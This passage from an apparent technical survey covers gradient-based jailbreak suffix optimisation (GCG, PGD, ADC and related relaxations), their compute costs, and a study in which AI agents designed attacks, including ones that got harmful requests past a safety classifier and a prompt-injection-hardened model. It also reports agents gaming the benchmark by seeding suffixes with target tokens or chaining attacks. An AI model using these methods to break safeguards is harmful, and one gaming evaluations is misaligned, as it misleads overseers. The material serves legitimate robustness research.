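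Nurlanov and colleagues used this to optimize suffixes on groups of open models, then tried them on closed ones. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 in a group of three raised the success rate on a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%, but lowered it on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 82.9% to 61.0%. Combining different tokenizers gives the attacker more models to choose from, but the best combination depends on the target.

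## Continuous relaxations and the return to real tokens

The token gradient is often a poor guide because replacing one token with another is always a large step. A continuous relaxation allows small steps by letting each position hold a mixture of tokens. The search can shift a little weight from one token to another, recompute the gradient and continue, much as PGD does with pixels. But the attacker needs real tokens in the end, and a mixture that works may stop working once it is rounded to them.

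### Mixtures of tokens

A mixture assigns a weight to every token in the vocabulary. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The set of all such mixtures is called the probability simplex:

$$\Delta = \left\{ x \in \mathbb{R}^V : x_v \geq 0, \; \sum_{v=1}^{V} x_v = 1 \right\}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, the simplex is a triangle whose corners are the three one-hot vectors. A 20-token suffix has 20 mixtures, one for each position, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings at each position.

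The simplex is convex, and unlike the set of token embeddings it has a well-behaved projection. To project a vector $y$, the attacker subtracts the same number $\psi$ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_v = \max(y_v - \psi, \, 0)$$

$\psi$ is the number that makes the result add up to 1. A computer can find it by sorting the entries, which takes far less time than running the model.

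In the earlier three-word example, the prompt contained "dog", and the slopes of the loss were 2 for "cat", −1 for "dog" and −3 for "sun". A gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights from (0, 1, 0) to (−0.2, 1.1, 0.3). Projecting with $\psi = 0.2$ gives (0, 0.9, 0.1), which is a tenth of the way from "dog" to "sun". Nearest-token projection would have moved the point back to "dog" after such a short step. As with pixels, a projected step that moves the point always lowers the linear approximation of the loss, because the simplex is convex.

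### The rounding gap

Only the corners of the simplex are real tokens. Attacks usually return to real tokens by picking the token with the largest weight at each position, which is also the nearest corner. The rounding gap is the rise in loss that this rounding causes.

Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the loss at a point $u$ is $(u - 0.5)^2$. Gradient descent easily finds the even mixture, $u = 0.5$, where the loss is 0, but rounding it to either token raises the loss to 0.25. A better optimizer would not help, because the mixture with the lowest loss is not a token.

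Some problems have no gap. In the earlier example with tokens A to D, token B has the lowest loss of any point in the square between them, so a search through mixtures can end at a real token. The size of the gap depends on how the loss varies between tokens, which the attacker does not know in advance.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that the loss rises sharply when they round the mixtures to real tokens only at the end. They explain that the optimized mixtures are usually spread over many tokens and therefore far from any corner, where all the weight is on one token. An even mixture of $k$ tokens is $\sqrt{1 - 1/k}$ away from the nearest corner, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.995 for a hundred. The corners themselves are 1.41 apart.

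Zhang and colleagues' single optimized embedding stopped working when they replaced it with a real token. To see how far such an embedding can move before it fails, they independently trained two working embeddings and measured the attack loss along the straight line between them. They concluded that rounding usually moves an embedding too far for the attack to keep working. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) likewise describes the final rounding as discarding precision gained in the continuous search.

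Papers on relaxations mostly report success rates after rounding, and rarely report the loss immediately before and after rounding. Much of the evidence about how much rounding raises the loss therefore comes from comparing methods that try to limit the increase in different ways.

### GBDA and random draws

The gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) by Guo and colleagues searches for a probability distribution over token sequences instead of a single mixture. Each position has a list of scores $\theta_v$, one per token, which softmax turns into probabilities. The goal is to minimize the average loss over sequences sampled from these probabilities.

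This objective has no rounding gap. In the two-token example, every draw gives one of the two tokens, each with a loss of 0.25, so the average loss is 0.25 whatever their probabilities. In general, the average loss over real sequences can never be lower than the loss of the best one.

The difficulty is that a random draw jumps from one token to another, so the attacker cannot differentiate through it. GBDA therefore replaces it with a softened draw, called Gumbel-softmax:

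$$x_v = \frac{e^{(\theta_v + n_v)/T}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{(\theta_u + n_u)/T}}$$

Here $n_v$ is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the largest $\theta_v + n_v$ would sample exactly from the softmax probabilities. The formula softens that choice into a mixture of tokens, which is almost a single token when the temperature $T$ is low and close to an even mixture when $T$ is high.

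With two equally likely tokens in the earlier example, the average loss is 0.25 for real draws, about 0.225 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.083 at a temperature of 1. A low temperature therefore gives a more accurate estimate of the loss. But at a low temperature, each draw is almost a single token and a small change in the scores usually has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero on most draws and very large on a few.

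After the optimization, GBDA draws sequences of real tokens until one works or it reaches a limit. It needs several tries because nothing forces the probabilities to concentrate on single tokens. If the most likely token at each of 20 positions had a probability of 90%, only about 12% of draws would contain all 20 of them.

GBDA worked well on text classifiers, lowering the accuracy of a BERT model on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5% and that of a GPT-2 model on film reviews from 93.8% to 7.6%. The relaxation also let Guo and colleagues add terms for fluency and similarity of meaning directly to the loss. However, these attacks only had to cause a wrong label, which is a much less demanding goal than making a model output a whole sequence of chosen tokens.

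### PEZ and straight-through gradients

PEZ, the method in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, works with embeddings instead of weights. It keeps a continuous prompt $P$ but never runs the model on it. At each step it rounds the prompt to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient to the unrounded prompt:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha \, \nabla \mathcal{L}\left(\Pi(P)\right)$$

This is a straight-through gradient. The model runs on the rounded prompt, but the update ignores the rounding. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Methods that keep a continuous copy of those weights reach higher accuracy and have replaced methods that rounded the weights after every step.

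The continuous copy adds up steps that are each too small to change a token. In the example with tokens A to D, nearest-token projection with a step size of 0.3 never left A. PEZ moves its continuous point to (0.3, 0.27) and then to (0.6, 0.54), where the nearest token is D, the worst of the four. The gradient at D pushes the point back towards A. After one more visit to D, the search reaches B on its seventh step and stays there.

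PEZ has no rounding gap, because every loss it computes belongs to a real prompt. But its gradients are less accurate, because each one describes the loss close to a token and PEZ applies it to a point that may be far away. PEZ can also go back and forth without settling, as it would in the two-token example, so the attacker has to keep track of the best prompt found so far. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does this in its tests, where it runs PEZ for 3,000 steps and returns the best-scoring prompt.

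PEZ did well at finding prompts that let an image generator recreate a given image. Its 8-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity between the original and generated images. A tool that used a captioning model and a large bank of keywords scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens and 0.539 when limited to 8.

GBDA and PEZ failed almost completely on chat models. In the 2023 comparison by Zou and colleagues, neither exceeded a 1% success rate on Llama 2, where GCG's lowest rate was 56%. GCG had used 16 times as many passes, but GBDA and PEZ still did far worse when *Claudini* later gave every method the same compute. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) also reports poor results with PEZ in attacks on safety training.

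### PGD for language models

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a relaxation could compete with GCG. The attack starts from random mixtures of tokens and repeats four operations.

1. Take a gradient step on the weights at every position.
2. Project each position back onto the simplex.
3. If a mixture is too evenly spread, push it towards a corner. This is the entropy projection.
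4. Round a copy to the heaviest tokens, run the model on it and save it if its loss is the lowest so far.

The search then continues from the mixtures, not from the rounded copy. The attacker needs only one of the many rounded copies made along the way to work, even if the final one does not.

The entropy projection measures how spread out a mixture is with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_v x_v^2$. The index is 0 for a single token, 0.5 for an even mixture of two and close to 1 for an even mixture of many. If it exceeds a limit $S$, the attack moves the mixture straight away from the even mixture of the same tokens until its distance from that point is

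$$R = \sqrt{1 - S - \frac{1}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. For example, the mixture (0.7, 0.3) has an index of 0.42, and a limit of 0.18 pushes it to (0.9, 0.1).

In the two-token example, the same limit reduces the rounding gap from 0.25 to 0.09, because the lowest loss still allowed is 0.16, at $u = 0.1$ and $u = 0.9$. But it also forbids mixtures between 0.1 and 0.9, so a search with small steps can no longer cross from one token to the other. With any vocabulary, a limit below 0.5 splits the simplex into separate regions, one around each token. A strict limit at the start would therefore confine the search to whichever tokens had the most weight early on.

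Geisler and colleagues deal with this by introducing the limit gradually, then varying both the limit and the step size in cycles. If the search goes too long without improving, it restarts from the best suffix so far. They also give each position a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much attention it can receive, so the search can gradually add or remove tokens.

With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. Across the three models tested, PGD matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. PGD ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, because a PGD step tests one rounded suffix instead of hundreds of candidates.

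The comparison has some weaknesses. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, so 60 seconds per request meant 25 minutes for the whole batch. GCG completed only about 18 steps in its 60 seconds, which is weak evidence of how it would perform over a full run of 500. Geisler and colleagues also chose PGD's settings from 128 trials, using 50 of the prompts. They did not test Llama 2, on which earlier relaxations had failed most clearly.

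The entropy projection contributed little. The mean loss was 0.078 with it and 0.085 without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. The simplex projection sets many weights to exactly zero, and in one example it helped narrow the search from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10.

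Hu and colleagues offer a further reason to avoid softmax. If $s_v$ is the slope of the loss for token $v$'s weight, the slope for its softmax score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_v} = x_v \left( s_v - \sum_{u=1}^{V} x_u s_u \right)$$

Because of the factor $x_v$, a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient, so its weight can hardly grow even if the token would now be a good choice. With the simplex projection, a token's weight can rise from zero in one step, as it did for "sun" in the three-word example.

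### ADC and adaptive sparsity

The attack that Hu and colleagues designed, adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization (ADC), limits the number of tokens in each mixture. After every gradient step, it keeps the $S$ largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The limit depends on how close the attack is to success:

$$S = e^{w}$$

where $w$ is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly. With 11 wrong tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, which is more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary and so no limit at all. With three wrong tokens it is about 20, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a real token. If $S$ is not a whole number, ADC gives some positions one token more than others. With one wrong token, $S$ is about 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix 14 positions keep three tokens and 6 keep two.

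This avoids a fixed schedule, because the search settles on tokens only as its mixtures begin to work. Hu and colleagues compared it with fixed limits by testing both on two models with harmful requests. The table gives the success rates.

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

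Limiting each position to one token removes the rounding gap, but also most of the benefit of searching over mixtures. With a limit of three, the attack on Llama 2 never succeeded, even though it tested a rounded suffix at every step. A looser limit makes low-loss mixtures easier to find, so the most likely explanation is that rounding them to real tokens raised the loss. The same limit hardly hurt the attack on Vicuna, so the gap depends heavily on the model.

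Sparsity makes ADC's gradients less reliable. Keeping only the largest weights is not a projection onto a convex set, so the guarantee for projected steps no longer applies. ADC relies on momentum to keep making progress. On Llama 2, it succeeded on 96.2% of requests with the usual momentum of 0.99, but on only 4.0% without momentum.

ADC also relies on restarts, running up to 5,000 steps from each of 16 random mixtures and stopping when one search succeeds. Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and Hu and colleagues count the backward pass as equal to a forward pass. The maximum is therefore the equivalent of 240,000 forward passes, or 93% of their figure for GCG.

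A combined attack, ADC+, runs 8 searches and then runs GCG on the best suffix for 100 steps. The table compares the three attacks on harmful requests and on the harder task of making the model output an exact string.

| Task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, harmful requests | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2, exact strings | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna, exact strings | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
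| Zephyr, exact strings | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Maximum compute relative to GCG | 100% | 93% | 67% |

ADC did worse than GCG at making Llama 2 produce exact strings, but combining the two did much better than either alone. Hu and colleagues found that ADC slows down once the loss is low, because its steps stay large. GCG is well suited to that stage, since a suffix that is already close may need only a few token swaps. The combination also succeeded on 26.5% of requests to a version of Zephyr trained to resist token-level attacks, compared with 0% for GCG alone.

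### Exponentiated gradient descent

An attacker can also stay on the simplex by multiplying the weights instead of adding to them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, use the update

$$x_v \leftarrow \frac{x_v \, e^{-\eta s_v}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} x_u \, e^{-\eta s_u}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weights stay positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. With the slopes from the three-word example and a step size of 0.1, an even mixture becomes 25% "cat", 34% "dog" and 41% "sun".

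A weight of zero stays at zero under this rule, so the search cannot start from a real token and starts from random mixtures instead. For the same reason, it never puts exactly all the weight on a single token, and a token with a tiny weight needs many steps to regain a large weight.

Biswas and colleagues prove that the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, provided that the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small enough. The proof does not cover models with certain common components, such as ReLU, or the version with the Adam optimizer used in their experiments. It also does not cover rounding. In the two-token example, the gradient is zero at the even mixture.

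To limit the gap, they add two terms to the loss. One keeps the mixtures from collapsing too early, and the other rewards a large top weight at each position. The strength of both terms rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 during the search. They report a much larger average top weight with these terms than without them. They had also tried Geisler and colleagues' entropy projection, but found that the relaxation error was still large.

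Like PGD, the attack rounds a copy at every step and returns the best rounded copy. Biswas and colleagues compared it with GCG, their own version of PGD, and an attack that optimizes embeddings freely and rounds them only at the end. They ran each method for the same number of steps on 200 requests per model.

| Model | Embeddings, rounded at the end | PGD | GCG | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
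| Llama 2 | 6.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 19.0% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 30.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 19.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 20.5% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 45.5% |

Rounding only at the end gave the lowest success rate on every model. The new method had the highest, even though each GCG step tests hundreds of suffixes and so takes far more computation. The comparison with PGD is less certain. PGD's original code was not public, so Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version, and PGD has many settings that affect its performance.

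Biswas and colleagues report much lower success rates on Llama 2 than Hu and colleagues, who found that GCG reached 53.8%. Biswas and colleagues used different requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate judges agreed. The median loss in their tests fell almost to zero within about 200 steps on every model, yet only a fifth of the attacks on Llama 2 succeeded. Rounding may explain part of this difference, but a low loss on the target's opening words also does not guarantee a harmful answer.

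In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) extended the method to find one suffix for 50 requests at a time. On one set of requests to Vicuna, the shared suffix worked for 30 of the 50, while separate searches had found a working suffix for only 15. So at least 15 of the separate searches failed even though a working suffix existed.

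### Relaxations since 2025

Newer work has mostly changed how and when the search switches from mixtures to single tokens. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) attacks process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. It optimizes up to 100 added tokens on the simplex and gradually increases a penalty on spread-out mixtures. With 100 tokens, one model's average score on a set of competition problems rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same approach raised the score from 0.305 to 0.924 on a newer set of problems.

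On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the score fell from 0.658 without added tokens to 0.437 with them. The paper interprets this as resistance to the attack, but the search was trying to raise the score, so it may have lost its progress when it returned to real tokens. The result does not rule out a harmful sequence.

The AI agents in *Claudini* tried many changes to these methods, again to make a model output 10 random tokens. Their best design for this task combined ADC with Li and colleagues' gradient scaling, which weakens the part of the gradient that flows through each block's calculation. Two agents based on different language models found this combination independently. After tuning, the combination reached a loss of 0.12 on the Qwen2.5 model used for development.

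Other ways of returning to tokens did much worse in the same experiment. A version of ADC that set a separate limit for each position, based on its entropy, had a loss of 12.1. A version with straight-through gradients and a falling temperature had a loss of 11.9. The agent tried each only once but tuned the successful design in 46 further versions, so better settings might have improved the other two.

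The gains also depended on the model. On new targets, the tuned design reduced the original ADC's loss from 8.62 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5 and from 6.63 to 4.49 on Llama 2, where GCG did slightly better at 4.15.

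## What the searches cost and how they compare at equal compute

One GCG step takes over a hundred times as much computation as one step of a relaxation, so the number of steps is a poor guide to what an attack costs. *Claudini* counts arithmetic operations instead, using a standard estimate. For a model with $N$ parameters, leaving out the embedding table, and a sequence of $i$ input and $o$ output tokens,

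$$\text{forward pass} = 2N(i+o), \qquad \text{backward pass} = 4N(i+o)$$

In the study's basic experiment, a 15-token suffix must produce a 10-token target, so each pass handles 25 tokens. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward pass takes $2 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 25 = 3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so the budget of $10^{17}$ operations allows about 286,000 forward passes. The table shows what else an attacker could run within that budget.

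| Unit of work | Cost in forward passes | Number within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one suffix | 1 | 286,000 |
| Computing one gradient | 3 | 95,000 |
| One relaxation step, with one rounded suffix tested | 4 | 71,000 |
| One GCG step, with 512 candidates | 515 | 555 |

GCG can therefore run slightly more than the 500 steps of its original setting. ADC, which runs 16 searches in parallel, can run about 4,500 steps of each. With a 100-token prompt and target, all these numbers would fall to a quarter, because every pass would process four times as many tokens.

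The formula slightly favours methods that rarely use gradients, because half of the compute it counts for a backward pass goes to weight gradients, which an attacker doesn't need. Leaving that half out would give a relaxation a third more steps for the same compute, but would change GCG's number of steps by less than 1%. The formula also doesn't count the compute saved by reusing calculations on the part of the prompt that stays the same.

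### The gap to image attacks

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. They put GCG at 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 500 steps, each with 512 tests and one gradient on each of two models. For images, they cite work in which 1 to 5 gradient computations were enough. The ratio is therefore between about 100,000 and 500,000.

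That ratio is for the quick image attacks used in training. A 20-step PGD attack takes 40 passes, so GCG takes about 13,000 times as many. AutoAttack can take 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on a single image, or about 8,800 passes, which lowers the ratio to 58. These ratios count only passes, and a pass through a 7-billion-parameter language model takes far more arithmetic than a pass through a typical image classifier, so the gap in compute is larger.

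Later attacks have narrowed the gap, though mostly according to measurements in the papers that introduced them. Probe sampling made a GCG step about 3.5 times as fast, and Geisler and colleagues matched GCG's results with PGD in as little as a tenth of the time. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* describes Soft-GCG, a relaxation that uses the same softened random draws as GBDA and lowers their temperature during the search. On Llama 2, it took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, and had a higher success rate. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues introduced BEAST, the gradient-free search that builds its suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*. One GPU minute is about 1/77 of the time a full GCG run takes on an A100.

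Even the largest of these speed-ups is less than a hundredfold, so at least three of the original five or six orders of magnitude remain. Some of the success rates behind the speed-ups are doubtful. The Soft-GCG comparison counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In another experiment in the same paper, requests with a GCG suffix scored 76% on this test, compared with 39% without a suffix, but two model-based judges scored the suffix at 0%. Soft-GCG succeeded on 33.6% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and on none to the 12-billion-parameter version. Gemma 3's large vocabulary may have made the search harder, but the researchers couldn't separate this from the effect of safety training.

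### Thirty-three attacks with the same budget

Each of these speed-ups comes from a different test, with its own models, targets and judge. *Claudini* ran 33 published methods through a single test. Each method had $10^{17}$ operations to make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens, with only the suffix in the prompt. *Claudini* compared the methods by token-forcing loss on five models, so the results don't depend on a judge.

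The reported losses appear to be averages per target token, so a model that gave all 128,256 of Llama 3's tokens equal probability would have a loss of 11.8. The table lists some of the untuned methods, including GCG with two later improvements (Li and colleagues' gradient scaling and TAO-Attack's direction-first ranking).

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
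|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with gradient scaling | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG with direction-first ranking | 5.16 | 3.84 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.88 | 3.26 |
| GCG with probe sampling | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
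| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| RAILS | 12.71 | 11.11 | 17.37 | 13.34 | 10.52 | 13.01 |
| BEAST | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 | 13.58 |

GCG, PGD and ADC are practically tied on average, but not on individual models. ADC had by far the lowest loss on the small Gemma 2 model but a much higher loss than GCG on Llama 2. Testing only one of these models could therefore have made either ADC or GCG look best, depending on the model chosen.

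PGD's tenfold advantage in time disappears here. Differences in hardware use can't explain much of this change. By the formula, GCG did the equivalent of about 78 forward passes per second in the test by Geisler and colleagues and PGD about 113, so PGD did at most about 50% more arithmetic per second. The length of the search is a more likely reason. GCG had completed only about 18 steps after a minute in that test, whereas the *Claudini* budget gives it 555. PGD may make faster progress at the start, especially on an easy model such as Vicuna.

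The gradient-free methods did far worse than the leading methods. The best of them, a genetic algorithm that breeds new suffixes from earlier ones, had an average loss of 10.51, more than twice GCG's. GBDA and PEZ, which use gradients, did slightly worse than the genetic algorithm, and another gradient-based relaxation had the highest average loss, 17.77. On Llama 3, the losses for RAILS and BEAST were only slightly better than if the model had given every token equal probability. By contrast, Nurlanov and colleagues found that random search nearly matched GCG on harmful requests to Llama 2. The difference is probably due to how many token swaps help. A chat model already gives a cooperative opening some probability, and many suffixes can raise it. When the target is ten random tokens, the model is almost certain not to produce it at first, so useful swaps are rare and a method that can shortlist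 them has a large advantage.

### What random targets leave out

The researchers chose random targets to compare the optimizers alone, since an attack can't exploit the meaning of a meaningless target. But many of the 33 methods were designed to break safety training, and part of their strength comes from how they use that setting, which random targets don't test.

The researchers removed most of these parts. They took out TAO-Attack's loss against refusals, which had raised its success rate much more than its new ranking did. They stopped PGD from weighting the first target token five times as heavily as the others, which makes sense when one word such as "Sure" decides whether the model will comply. They removed the prompt template, prepared starting suffixes and judge from one random search. Where methods had rewarded answers that another model rated as harmful, the researchers used the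 number of matched target tokens instead.

SlotGCG lost the most obvious advantage, because it normally inserts its tokens at well-chosen places within the user's request, and this task has no request. The researchers filled half of the suffix with fixed random tokens to provide such places, so SlotGCG had about half as many tokens to optimize as the other methods. Its average loss was 11.24.

Most of RAILS's success on harmful requests came from generating answers to 100 of its suffixes and keeping those that worked, a step that can't lower the loss. BEAST favors tokens that are likely to follow the text so far, and there is little reason to expect such text to produce an unlikely answer. The researchers warn that a method with a poor rank here isn't necessarily weak. The ranking is good evidence about which method can lower a difficult loss with a given amount of computation, but much weaker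 evidence about which would break a chat model first.

### What the AI agents changed

The study's main experiment also started from the 33 methods. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the existing algorithms and their results, wrote a new one, ran it on a computing cluster and used the outcome to plan the next. The agent never wrote suffixes. It made 100 such attempts against random targets, first on Qwen2.5, then on Llama 2 and finally on Gemma, moving to the next model when progress stalled.

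For comparison, the researchers tuned the 25 best existing methods with Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings. Each method got 100 trials on Qwen2.5. The agent's two best designs tied on average, and the next table shows losses on new targets for one of them and for three tuned methods.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
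| Agent's design | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Best tuned method, a GCG variant by Li and colleagues | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |

A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a probability of about 16% per target token, and 2.51 to about 8%. The agent's lead is large on Qwen2.5 and on Llama 3, which it had never worked with. But on Llama 2, plain GCG with better settings clearly beats it, even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 attempts on that model.

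Tuning on one model can also worsen results on another. ADC's new settings lowered its loss on Qwen2.5 from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. The agent worked on three models and Optuna on only one, so some of the agent's lead may come from the extra models rather than from a better algorithm.

The winning design combined ADC with gradient scaling, and most of the agent's later versions changed only its settings. One strong version ran 6 searches in parallel instead of ADC's usual 16, which gives each search more than twice as many steps for the same compute. When the researchers gave the agent only GCG to start from, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it could still search the internet for other methods.

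The agent's more original ideas dealt with searches that had stopped improving. One replaced some tokens at random after a long stretch without progress, and another first went back to the best mixture found so far. Neither beat the simpler combination on random targets.

They were more useful in a separate experiment on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. Each attack had a budget of $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The best existing method got 47.5% of 40 harmful requests past the model, and the best designs from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past it. Both designs were extensions of GCG rather than relaxations. The better one alternated between searching and randomly changing a few tokens of the best suffix. So the agents' best algorithm depended on the task, just as the ranking of the older methods did.

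Some agents found ways around the test. GPT-5.5 started its search from the 10 target tokens, which fit within the 15-token suffix, because a model will often repeat text it has just been given. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any genuine search achieved, and the researchers excluded it. In one run against the safeguard model, Claude ran out of real improvements and began lengthening the suffix, trying many random starting points, and starting each attack from the suffix the previous one had found. Chaining attacks this way reduced the loss on the training request to 0.028, but each attack relied on computation done in earlier ones.

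Equal-compute comparisons don't count the compute used to design an attack. If each of the agent's 100 attempts used the full budget on five training targets, the run took about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, enough for 500 finished attacks. Tuning 25 methods with Optuna would have taken another 25 times that amount. This extra compute matters little to someone planning thousands of attacks, who can reuse the design.

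### Transfer to a hardened model

The researchers then tried the new algorithms on a task the agents had not seen, which was to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B. This model is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in documents. Each test combined a harmless instruction from the user with a document that contained a competing instruction and an optimized 20-token suffix. The attack succeeded if the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction.

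With $10^{18}$ operations per attack, the best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best conventionally tuned method. Because the model is larger, this budget allows about as many passes as $10^{17}$ operations would on a 7-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best agent-designed method succeeded in 92% of cases. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely adapted their algorithms to random targets.

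The attack that scored 100% fed token IDs directly to the model, and the researchers did not check whether each suffix would survive conversion to text and back. An attacker who can only place text in a document might therefore succeed less often. The 82% result has the same limitation, so the comparison between the methods is probably sound. The agents' lead could be somewhat inflated, though, since the researchers kept one design for evaluation partly because it had done well on this model.

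### Attacks inside the training loop

The compute a search takes matters most to developers who want to train a model against it. In adversarial training, developers attack the current model, train it to respond properly to the attacked inputs, and then attack the updated model, because the old attacks may no longer work. On images, the 7-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used makes each training step take about eight times as much compute. Jain and colleagues point out that even strong schemes for continuous data use fewer than 10 gradient steps.

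GCG is far too slow to generate a new suffix for every training example. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 harmful requests and wants a separate suffix for each. At 77 minutes per search, a single A100 would need about 535 days for one pass through the requests. An attack 33 times as fast would still need 16 days, and the developer would have to repeat the searches as the model changed. Geisler and colleagues give the same reason for wanting an attack that needs less compute, since discrete searches typically call the model more than 100,000 times.

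Jain and colleagues avoided the search by mixing human-written attack prompts into the training data. Optimized suffixes worked about as well after this training as before.

A more common substitute is to attack the embeddings and never return to tokens. The developer adds a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings of a request, chooses it with a few steps of PGD and trains the model's weights $\theta$ to give the desired answer $y$ anyway:

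$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\theta}(E x + \delta,\; y) \right]$$

Here the loss is low when the model answers as the developer wants, so the attacker raises it. Jain and colleagues cite an early version from 2019, which was meant to improve a model's ordinary performance rather than its robustness.

Each gradient step on the embeddings takes about as much computation as a training step, so training with a five-step attack takes about six times as much computation as training without one. A full GCG run takes roughly 17,000 times as much computation as the five-step attack. At the same rate of arithmetic, attacking all 10,000 requests would take about 45 minutes with the embedding attack and 535 days with GCG.

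Embedding-space training takes less compute because it solves a different problem, protecting the model against small changes to embeddings rather than swaps of whole tokens. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the ball around a token's embedding contains no other token's embedding, so a model could resist every change in the ball and still fail when an attacker swaps one word. With a large $\varepsilon$, the ball contains many points that no text can produce, and training uses compute to protect the model against inputs it will never receive. The method therefore works only if resistance to these artificial inputs carries over to real suffixes, and developers can't tell from the training loss whether it does.

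Training a model against an attack that takes little compute may not always protect it from attacks that take more. The image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack resisted that attack but not PGD. The version of the language model Zephyr trained to resist token-level attacks withstood GCG but not always the combination of ADC and GCG. A developer who trains with a low-compute attack therefore still has to test the finished model with more compute-intensive ones. Those attacks take too much compute to run on every training example, but the developer can run them on a test set of a few hundred requests.

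## Language models that propose candidate prompts

Every prompt search repeatedly proposes candidate prompts and scores them. It draws the candidates from a proposal distribution, which GCG builds from the token gradient. An attacker can instead use a language model, which needs no gradient to propose candidates and has already been trained to produce readable text.

### One-token swaps and whole rewrites

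Let $x$ be the current prompt and $q(x' \mid x)$ the probability that the search draws $x'$ as its next candidate. GCG's original setting has 20 positions with 256 shortlisted tokens each, and every shortlisted swap is equally likely:

$$q(x' \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{20 \times 256} = \dfrac{1}{5120} & \text{if } x' \text{ is a shortlisted swap} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

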